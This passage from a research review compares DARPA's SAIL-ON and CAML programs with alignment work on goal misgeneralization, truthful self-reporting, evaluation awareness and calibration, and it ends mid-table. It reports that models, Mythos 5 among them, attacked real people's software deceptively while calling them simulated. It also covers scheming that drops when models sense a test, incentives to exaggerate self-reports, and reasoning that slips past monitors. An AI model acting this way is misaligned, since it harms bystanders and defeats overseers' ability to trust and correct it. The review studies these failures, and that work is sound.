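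Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that uses regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. An automatic adversary searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, the agent generalized correctly with every version of this method when 1 percent of the original levels distinguished the goals. Less advanced versions failed when such levels were rarer, and in one maze with keys and chests, a poor estimate of regret made the method worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to generate or find them before deployment.

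### Reporting limits truthfully

The self-assessments in CAML's experiments could be wrong, but the systems had nothing to gain from a false report. That could change if people used the reports to choose between systems. Zhou gives the example of a rider choosing between two cars. If training rewarded a car for being chosen, the car would earn more reward by exaggerating its abilities.

Under the Brier score, a system that reports *f* when its true chance of success is *q* pays an expected penalty of (*f* − *q*)² for the error. Now suppose training adds a reward of *b* × *f*, because higher reports lead to more work. The best report becomes:

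*f* = *q* + *b* / 2

With *q* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.4, the system does best by reporting 0.6. More training would make it better at giving this false report.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system that learns to pursue human approval of its code instead of useful code. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as good code is the best way to gain approval. But if the system cannot finish a feature, it could lose approval by reporting the failure accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues treat honest outputs as a separate problem from calibration, and they note that language models sometimes give worse answers when they can give better ones.

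An outside check helps only if training does not teach the system to get around it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) suggests using anomaly detectors to catch misaligned behavior but warns that a system trained against a detector will exploit the detector's weaknesses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns getting models to reveal what they know, shows more generally that training in an environment consistent with two goals may produce the wrong one. Telling the truth and saying what a checker will accept could be two such goals, because they differ only when the checker is mistaken.

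### Behaving the same in tests and in use

If a system takes no harmful action in 300 independent tests, a standard calculation puts its true rate of harmful actions below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies in use only if the system behaves there as it does in tests.

Shah and colleagues explain how this condition could fail by comparing two very capable systems. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other pursues a different goal but can predict that its operators would shut it down if it behaved badly. Both behave identically in training, so developers cannot tell from good training results which one they have built. The argument does not establish how likely the second kind of system is.

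A milder problem is that a model could behave differently in tests without planning to, just because tests differ from real use. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, reports that special training cut signs of covert scheming in two OpenAI models about 30-fold, though some of the reduction may have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

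This requirement may conflict with the need to notice unfamiliar conditions, because a system that is sensitive to small differences between situations is also better able to tell a test from real use. Developers would want it to use those differences to warn people about unusual conditions, but not to decide how well to behave.

### How the programs' designs compare

The table compares these requirements with what the two programs set out to do, not with how well the resulting systems worked.

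| Requirement | SAIL-ON | CAML |
|---|---|---|
| Notice changes that matter for safety | Agents report any novelty, and evaluators also score their performance on the task | Systems record the conditions they meet and find out which ones affect their behavior |
| Stop or ask | Agents adapt by themselves, though the military scenario gives partial credit for aborting | A person reads the system's report and decides how much autonomy to give it |
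| Keep the intended goal | The designers or the game supply the goal | Descriptions of the system's strategies might reveal an unintended goal, but this is not a stated aim |
| Report limits truthfully | Evaluators compare alarms with the actual time of the change | Measures check whether reports are accurate, but not whether they stay accurate under an incentive to exaggerate |
| Behave the same in tests | A firewall hides the novelties, but the agents play in an openly experimental setting | The published summary of the solicitation describes no such check |

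DARPA's goals differ most sharply from those of alignment researchers on asking for help. DARPA wanted SAIL-ON agents to need as little help as possible, which made sense for a program about adapting independently. But scoring agents on how well they do without help gives designers little reason to build agents that know when to hand over control.

CAML's design is closer to what alignment researchers describe because it leaves the decision to a person. But that person relies on the system's report, so a false report could lead them to grant more autonomy when the system needs supervision.

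### The case for the programs' approach

A system can respond to unfamiliar conditions by slowing down, stopping or asking for help only if something detects that they are unfamiliar. Several alignment proposals therefore depend on the ability SAIL-ON studied. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimous agreement could make the system too cautious. Acharya and colleagues used a similar ensemble to measure gaps in a robot's knowledge.

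The detectors also have to work under unfamiliar conditions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that a single calibrated threshold on a warning signal was simple and effective, but that the quality of the signal limits how well such a monitor works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors reading a language model's internal states performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations. Research on distribution shift is directly relevant to this problem, whatever the monitored system's goals are.

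Unreliability may also be a more common source of harm at present than wrong goals. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations" alongside dangerous goals as a route to catastrophe. In HiL-Bench, agents that passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks with complete information passed only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Most of the leading agents failed confidently without asking. Neither source measures how much harm comes from each cause, but better detection of missing information would help with these failures even if no system had a wrong goal.

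Alignment researchers could also borrow a method from defense research that the goal misgeneralization experiments lacked, in which evaluators choose the test changes in secret. Langosco and colleagues themselves chose the changes that would separate the coin from the end of the level, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. Such examples show that the problem can occur but are little help in estimating how often it does. Shah and colleagues would like researchers to vary features that stayed fixed in training and estimate what fraction of these changes cause goal misgeneralization. That estimate would be more credible if a team like SAIL-ON's evaluators chose the changes.

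### Does better adaptation make systems safer?

Hendrycks and colleagues list adaptation to a changing world among the aims of safety research. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that methods for handling a particular cause of distribution shift can achieve a concrete safety goal, and that researchers on distribution shift and AI safety can adapt some of each other's methods.

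*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the main counterargument. A system might plan with one component that predicts the effects of its actions and another that judges which outcomes are good. If the judgments are biased, better predictions help the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. HYDRA, the SAIL-ON planner, repairs only the part that predicts effects. That was appropriate in games whose designers had specified the goal correctly, but the same repair could increase the harm from a system with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about methods that improve robustness without preventing goal misgeneralization.

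A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *c* be the chance that a system achieves whatever it pursues, and *w* the chance that it pursues the wrong goal. Success at the right goal is worth 1, success at the wrong goal costs *H*, and failure causes an accident that costs *A*. The expected value is:

*c* × [(1 − *w*) − *w* × *H*] − (1 − *c*) × *A*

Greater competence raises this value only if *H* < (1 − *w* + *A*) / *w*. If the system has the wrong goal 10 percent of the time and accidents do no harm, competence helps as long as success at the wrong goal does less than 9 times as much harm as success at the right one does good. If each accident does 5 times as much harm as success at the right goal does good, the limit rises to 59. A delivery robot that often crashes and has little power to cause wider damage probably falls below the limit, but a system that could disable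 its own oversight might exceed it. Langosco and colleagues emphasize cases like the second, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

The calculation treats *w* as fixed, but adaptation could change it. The agent that followed the anti-expert received penalties that it should have taken as a reason to stop, so an agent that adapted to its rewards as well as to its partner could have found the right order. The tree-cutting agent eventually corrected itself this way. Such adaptation can repair a wrong goal if the feedback is correct and the damage is reversible. Without such feedback, predicting the world better does not change the goal.

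Training that makes an agent more competent may do little to teach it the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, which taught it to handle new obstacles but not to look for the coin. Its goal improved only when the researchers varied the coin's position. Developers who want both competence and the right goal therefore have to vary the conditions that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, which is difficult when they don't know what those substitutes are.

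## How current language models handle unfamiliar situations

Since SAIL-ON ended in 2023, companies have turned large language models into agents that run software and carry out long tasks. These agents learn how their environment works from training and from what they observe during the task, rather than from a hand-written model like the one HYDRA repaired. Researchers therefore have to test whether the agents notice a change and how they respond.

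### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to be unlike existing ones. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The instructions tell it that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

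The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is:

score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent. Later levels count more because they combine what earlier levels taught. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

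According to the April 2026 revision of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March release, 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent. The official test used 55 games that the foundation keeps private. An agent would earn about 0.5 percent by matching the human player on the first level of four games and failing everything else.

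The foundation had ten people try each game and kept the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore does not mean that every person can solve them. The human action count also comes only from people who finished the level, so the scores compare agents with successful players, not with everyone who tried.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent on the same 55 games. No higher score under the same conditions appears to have been published by early October 2026.

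The report also gives a score of 99.9 percent from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The March scores came from a minimal interface, so 62.7 percent is the figure to compare with them.

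The harness strongly affects scores. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

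The higher figure is still informative, because people who use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features would have a setup closer to the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter is also not designed around these particular games, and the foundation has more reason to distrust harnesses that are. With a handcrafted harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another.

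Astra's method resembles that of the SAIL-ON planners. Astra wrote compact notes on the objects, the rules and its planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it built simulators of individual games, and for one game it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. HYDRA made the same comparison, but its designers wrote the model and the list of possible repairs. Astra produced its own model of each game, which removes one of the main limits of the SAIL-ON planners, at least in small games with fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize emphasizes that the games are much simpler than the real world and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

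ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the hardest part of a SAIL-ON trial, which was discovering that the rules an agent had learned no longer worked. ARC-AGI-3 agents know from the first move that they do not know the rules, so they have every reason to explore.

### When the rules change partway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this for language models. In each task, the agent receives a series of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare. Each case is described by a set of numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions that range from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can invent cases and see how well each action would have worked, and it decides how many to try.

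Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one that used to matter, and the effect of a second factor reverses. The table shows results for eight models. Random choices score 0 for accuracy and perfect choices score 100. The second column measures how well the model identified what had changed, also out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Identification of the change | Invented cases per task |
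|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5 |

Six of the models learned enough before the change that their accuracy could fall. It fell by 26.9 points on average in the first batch of cases after the change. By the last two batches, it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

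In 36 percent of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could assess, the model described the same rule before and after the change. Models also recognized a new factor more easily than a reversed one. They identified the new factor but missed the reversal in 17.7 percent of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the new factor in 4.1 percent. Revising something already learned is apparently harder for a model than adding something new.

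When Wang and colleagues required every model to try a minimum number of cases, the average number tried rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Letting models keep the results of past cases in view raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reason fairly well from good evidence but choose uninformative cases to test, though they did not measure the quality of those choices directly.

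Across the eight models, the correlation between identifying the change and overall accuracy is about 0.93. In SAIL-ON's Monopoly trials, the correlation between detecting a change and winning was only about 0.17. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers eight models on the same task and the second covers one agent in nine settings. The first may also be high because stronger models are better at everything. But the contrast fits *NovPhy*'s finding that people needed to notice a change mainly when it made their old approach wrong, as a reversed factor does.

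Singh and colleagues tested agents on software tasks after breaking an assumption behind a solution that normally works. For example, a folder that a program usually writes to might be read-only. The change is there from the start, so the agent expects the usual approach to work because of its training, not because it worked earlier in the task.

In the easiest of three task sets, seven models passed an average of 84 percent of the ordinary tasks and 53 percent of the changed versions. In the other two sets, the average fell from 64 to 38 percent and from 56 to 40 percent. Telling the models about the change recovered 72 percent of the loss in the easiest set, so most of that loss came from having to discover and understand the change during the task, not from being unable to work around it.

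Models that noticed the change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each noticed it in about 80 percent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79 percent of attempts and revised its approach in 78 percent, while Grok diagnosed the cause in 55 percent and revised its approach in 47 percent. Characterizing the change seems to have mattered more here than in SAIL-ON, perhaps because a diagnosis such as "this folder is read-only" identifies what the agent needs to fix.

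The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues derived the changes from its solutions and kept only tasks that it could solve at least once after the change. A judge based on the same model also labeled the stages.

Training on ordinary tasks did little to help a model adapt to changed ones. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way by reinforcement learning, its pass rate rose from 36 to 57 percent on ordinary tasks but only from 7 to 11 percent on changed ones. When changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, the model passed 28 percent of the changed test tasks and did about as well as before on the ordinary ones. Like Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, it learned mainly to handle what varied in training.

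Singh and colleagues' definition of adaptation also raises a safety problem. In their read-only folder example, the agent can succeed by restoring its own write access. That is a sensible repair if the folder is read-only by accident, but someone may have locked it on purpose. A test that checks only whether the agent completed the task rewards it for getting past the restriction either way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating constraints, and propose tests that include areas agents should leave alone.

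### Telling a test from real use

An agent that compares its situation with what it normally encounters can also notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first informal report of this to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. While looking for a piece of information in a long document, the model commented that someone might have inserted an out-of-place sentence as a joke or to test its attention. The model was right that the sentence was out of place, and a test was the most likely explanation.

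Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50.

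The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model always scored highest. These scores measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show how often a model considers the question during a task.

The ratings also depended on which model had produced a real-use transcript. This accounted for 11 percent of the variation, because every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. Li and colleagues correct for this only partly, so small differences between models mean little.

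Other methods support the main finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, scoring above 0.70 at the best layer. A model can therefore represent the difference without mentioning it.

Some models do mention being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the rate at which the model voiced this awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned it in under 1 percent of cases, but they did not behave as if they were unaware. The rate at which models mention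 being tested is therefore a lower limit on how often they recognize it.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with conventional tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures of awareness, rates in the simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, much closer than rates in the conventional tests.

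*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic setting and awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulated files and tools can remove only the cues in the setting, so a task that offers an unusually convenient chance to deceive someone may still look like a test.

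### What recognizing a test does to behavior

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the work behind the 30-fold drop in signs of scheming that ARI reported. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend. The training taught models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Like ARI, both organizations cautioned that the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

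If the trained o3 recognized 80 percent of the tests and never acted covertly in those, the measured rate of 0.4 percent would come entirely from the other 20 percent, where the rate would be 2 percent. That would be five times the reported figure, though still far below the overall rate of 13 percent before training. If the model instead recognized 97 percent of the tests, the rate in the rest would be about 13 percent, the same as the overall rate before training.

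Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested was part of the cause. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarizes interventions in those tests, where removing the models' awareness reliably increased misbehavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that inserting reasoning about being tested also changed the rate of covert actions, and that models that voice this awareness often behave more safely.

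Other results are less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In experiments that strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

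The disagreement may arise partly because recognizing a test can change a model's behavior in two ways. The model may behave better if it concludes that someone is judging its conduct, or do things it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that the situation isn't real and nobody could be hurt. Li and colleagues include both among the ways awareness can distort a test. Developers usually worry about the first, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

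### When a model treated real people as part of a test

The second possibility had consequences outside the laboratory in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organizations unconnected to the tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the most serious case. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had a legitimate task in a test environment but could also reach the real internet. It tried to insert harmful code into software that an uninvolved person maintained and used deception to get the change accepted.

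The model called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as simulated parts of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake, meaning one that the available evidence supported. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with every action simulated, or asked it directly about the situation.

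With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 31 percent.

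When asked, the model could draw the right conclusion from the same information, so better detection alone would not have closed this gap. A SAIL-ON evaluator who scored only the model's answers would have recorded a successful detection and characterization. Only the model's actions showed that the conclusion had not affected its plan.

The model's reasons for calling people simulated were often poor. In one case, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was itself an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file did not show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification in the tested models' answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have supported both conclusions.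 The researchers say this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three of the six. Models reasoned explicitly about possible harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

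Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that the scenario could be an alignment test, so the result does not establish how it would behave elsewhere. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

That difficulty applies to the whole follow-up study, since its scenarios were simulated and some models may have attacked because they correctly detected that nobody was at risk. But the original incident involved real people, and the model's stated belief was false. The researchers also note that some models' outputs describe ordinary use as a simulation. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

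Such reasoning can also mislead the people or software monitoring a model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own earlier incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably not have flagged the behavior because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. After its own incident, AISI isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring, so that a model could do no harm even if it tried.

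## How well current language models know and report their limits

CAML's systems estimated their chances of success by running simulations or by training a second network on past errors. A user can get such an estimate from a language model by asking for it in plain words. If the model gives an estimate of 80 percent but succeeds only half the time, the estimate alone doesn't show why it was wrong. The model may have no useful information about its own ability. It may have that information but answer too confidently because its training rewarded confident answers. It may also give a false report because a true one would put it at a disadvantage.

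### What models can predict before they start

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two kinds of self-assessment on questions with short answers. In one, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the other, the researchers trained the model to predict whether it knew the answer before it proposed one. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. The trained predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated there. Forecasts for the simulated robots in CAML's field were also least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

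Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

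Calibration and ranking are separate abilities. A model can be well calibrated on average without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, like the car that always stated 95 percent confidence. A model that states 90 percent confidence on tasks it can solve and 80 percent on tasks it can't ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

Barkan and colleagues also tested what the forecasts are worth. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. It gave its chance of success, *p*, and then accepted or declined. Accepting is worth, in dollars:

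*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

To maximize profit, a model should therefore accept only when *p* is above 50 percent. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. On average, a model that accepts every offer then earns nothing, while one that accepts only the tasks it can solve earns 50 cents per offer.

The models could see the results of earlier jobs and learn from them. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing.

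Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it began to use its existing ranking of the tasks, not because the ranking improved. Suppose a model can solve two-thirds of the jobs in the half it rates highest and one-third of the others. Accepting every job earns nothing, but accepting only the higher-rated half earns 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 17 cents per offer.

All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50 percent, even after failing about half of the tasks they had attempted. Their decisions were roughly rational given these forecasts, so the problem was the forecasts. This also suggests that the stated forecasts reflect whatever guides the models' choices.

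The experiments don't show that a model can observe its own workings. Its training data may contain a lot about which programming problems are difficult and which mistakes language models make, and that general knowledge alone could let it rank tasks better than chance. Researchers could test this by asking a second model to forecast the first one's results from the same information. If the second model forecast them equally well, the first would have shown no special insight into its own abilities.

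### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Longer tasks give an agent more evidence for judging whether it will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. For each model, separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. These agents could read files but not run or change code. One saw only the task and the original software, another read the record of the work when it was 25, 50 and 75 percent complete, and a third reviewed the finished repair.

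| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | Estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99 percent, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

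Estimates of success usually fell as the work progressed, but they fell about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was below its actual success rate, though the paper found overconfidence in general. An operator who stopped every task the model had begun to doubt would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

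Seeing the finished repair did not clearly help either. For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterward (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini). Guessing would score 0.50. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45 percent chance of success because the repair required an exact name that it had no way to look up. The agent that reviewed the finished repair gave 82 percent, but the repair failed.

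Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence. The share of failed repairs that received an estimate of 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent. For GPT, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally, by 11 and 12 percentage points, so GPT did not become better at finding faults. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 for good ones, which is more useful, though the difference was not statistically significant.

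A developer can correct general overconfidence without changing the model. A standard statistical adjustment to GPT's ordinary reviews reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment does not help identify which repairs will fail, because it leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged. It also depends on future tasks resembling those used to fit it.

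Agreement between models was little help as a check on their predictions. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87 percent of them, and only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. Under some alignment proposals, systems defer to people when several models disagree, but models that are optimistic about the same tasks would rarely trigger that safeguard.

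Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern on 499 tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They asked the model doing each task for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' test. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told their agent to look for signs of confusion. Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks.

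Both studies found that watching the work adds little reliable information. In Barkan and colleagues' test, only four of ten models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first action. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. Both teams tested models released before spring 2026, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

Kaddour and colleagues' design cannot show whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself, because the agents making the estimates were fresh copies that read a record, as an outside reviewer would. The researchers did have models review one another's repairs, but to test for favoritism. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than other models' repairs, while Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. All of these reviews were overconfident, so favoritism does not explain the main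 result.

### Training an agent to forecast failure

A model may contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports evidence of this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three sets of text-based tasks, including online shopping. At first, the model's stated confidence predicted success little better than chance. Its token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, predicted success better on all three sets.

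Hathidara then trained the model to give better forecasts. It attempted each task six times and stated its confidence, *c*, at every step. If *Y* is 1 for an attempt that eventually succeeds and 0 for one that fails, each step earned a reward of:

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

The training uses a reward based on the Brier score, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. On simulated household tasks, four versions of the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that most attempts fail, which lowered its average confidence from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent.

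The forecasts also became better at separating successes from failures. Hathidara looked at the 10 percent of early steps where the model was most confident. Before training, 49 percent of these steps belonged to successful attempts, and afterward 56 to 66 percent did. The overall success rate stayed near 20 percent.

Hathidara points out that a forecast can look good because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. On the household tasks, about 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but only 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts ran about four times as long as successful ones. A program that lowered its forecast at every step would therefore score well without assessing how the attempt was going. In recordings from two of the three sets of tasks, the step number and the length of the output predicted success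 better than the trained model's stated confidence.

To remove these effects, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the opening steps, the household agent scored 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, with no detectable improvement. It had learned earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the model got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

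An operator could use such an agent to decide which tasks to assign, but could not rely on it to signal that a particular attempt had gone wrong. The improvement is also weak evidence that the agent observes itself, because a second model could learn the same ranking from a list of tasks and their results. Hathidara did not test this. Each version in the household experiments was trained only once, so some differences between versions may be due to chance.

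### Why a model guesses when it is unsure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident false answers to the way developers train and score models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that.

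Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing is worth *p* and abstaining is worth nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worth making. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for answering becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

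OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The results show how much the scoring rule can matter. The scores below are points per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
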